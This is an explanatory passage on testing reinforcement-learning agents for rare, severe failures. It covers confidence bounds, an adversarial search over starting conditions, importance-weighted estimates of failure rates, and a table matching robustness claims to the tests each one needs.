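Tests without an adversary can give a misleading estimate of performance even in ordinary use if failures are rare and severe. Suppose a robot earns 3,000 points in a normal episode, but in one episode out of 1,000 it destroys itself and loses a million points. Its expected return is about 2,000. A test of 100 episodes has a 90% chance of containing no such accident, in which case the average return is 3,000.

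If each episode fails with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ independent episodes is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for $p$ gives roughly

$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

which is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the failure rate. After 100 episodes without a fall, the robot might still fall in 3% of them. To support a claim of less than one fall in 10,000, the developer needs 30,000 episodes without any. Medical researchers use the same rule for drug trials in which nobody reports a side effect, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask as well how thoroughly the trial looked for one. A robotics test has the same weakness if, say, the software records falls but not overheated motors.

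In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) looked for a faster way to find failures. Their adversary chooses the starting conditions but does not otherwise interfere with the agent. It chooses only conditions that could occur in ordinary use, so a long enough test without an adversary would find the same failures. The adversary needs a network that predicts which conditions are likely to make the agent fail. The finished agent fails too rarely to provide enough training data for this network, so they trained it on failures by earlier versions of the agent that failed more often, which were already in the training log.

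The adversarial search was tested on a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing and on a simulated racing car. In the median case, random testing needed about 110,000 episodes to find one fall by the humanoid, and the search needed 33. That cut the time from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. For the car, the search took 5 episodes instead of 1,000. The humanoid had trained for fewer than 300,000 episodes, so a developer who wanted a 95% chance of seeing a fall with random testing would have had to test it for longer than it had trained.

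The humanoid result also shows that a robot can have a low failure rate without being robust. The robot fell once in 110,000 episodes, but someone able to choose its starting position could make it fall about once in every 33 attempts.

The search can also estimate the ordinary failure rate, provided that the tester corrects for having chosen difficult conditions. If $p_X$ is how often a starting condition occurs normally and $q$ how often the tester chooses it, the estimate is

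$$\hat P=\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{p_X(X_t)}{q(X_t)}\,C_t$$

where $C_t$ is 1 if episode $t$ ends in failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose risky positions make up 1% of normal starts and half of the test. Each failure from one of them then counts as a fiftieth of a failure. For the humanoid, this method needed 15,000 episodes to come within a factor of three of the true rate with 95% reliability, and random testing needed 510,000.

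Uesato and colleagues also used their method to pick the most reliable of 50 versions of the humanoid. After 500,000 episodes of random testing, 36 of the 50 had never failed, so those tests gave no way to choose between them. Choosing with their method led to a failure rate less than a third as high as choosing with random tests.

The search's weak point is its predictor, which may direct it to the wrong places if the finished agent fails in ways that its earlier versions didn't. Relying on earlier failures also limited a simpler search, which replayed the starting positions that had caused falls in training. It was often much faster than random testing, but it found no failures in one of the five humanoids because that agent had learned to handle those positions. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the search, which at worst doubles the amount of testing.

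Recent work faces the same problem of rare failures. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) describes a policy for the four-legged Go2 robot that fails about 3.6 times in 10,000 episodes, so collecting a hundred failures would take roughly 280,000 episodes. The paper also favours difficult conditions and reweights the results, but gives every condition some chance of being selected. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) starts with the hardest tasks and, if they reveal no failures, spreads its tests evenly over the rest. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) applies reweighting to language models, whose output is partly random, so an agent might delete a database in one run out of a very large number.

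### Which test each claim needs

The table lists common claims about a hardened policy, from the easiest to support to the hardest. In every test, the policy is frozen.

| Claim | Test it needs | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| "It works normally" | No adversary, held-out conditions | $J(\pi_A,0)$ is high enough, allowing for measurement error |
| "Hardening cost little" | The same test on the hardened and the ordinary policy | $J(\pi_0,0)-J(\pi_A,0)$ is small |
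| "It rarely fails in normal use" | Many independent episodes, or a search for failures with reweighting | With no failures in $n$ episodes, $3/n$ is below the acceptable rate |
| "It resists this attacker" | That attacker, with fixed settings, against both policies | $J(\pi_A,\nu)$ is high enough, and higher than $J(\pi_0,\nu)$ |
| "It resists new attackers with this much training" | Many attackers of several kinds, each trained against the finished policy | The lowest return is high enough, though a better attacker might lower it |
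| "It resists all attackers of this strength" | A certificate for a stated class of attacks and a stated limit | The guaranteed return $L$ is high enough |
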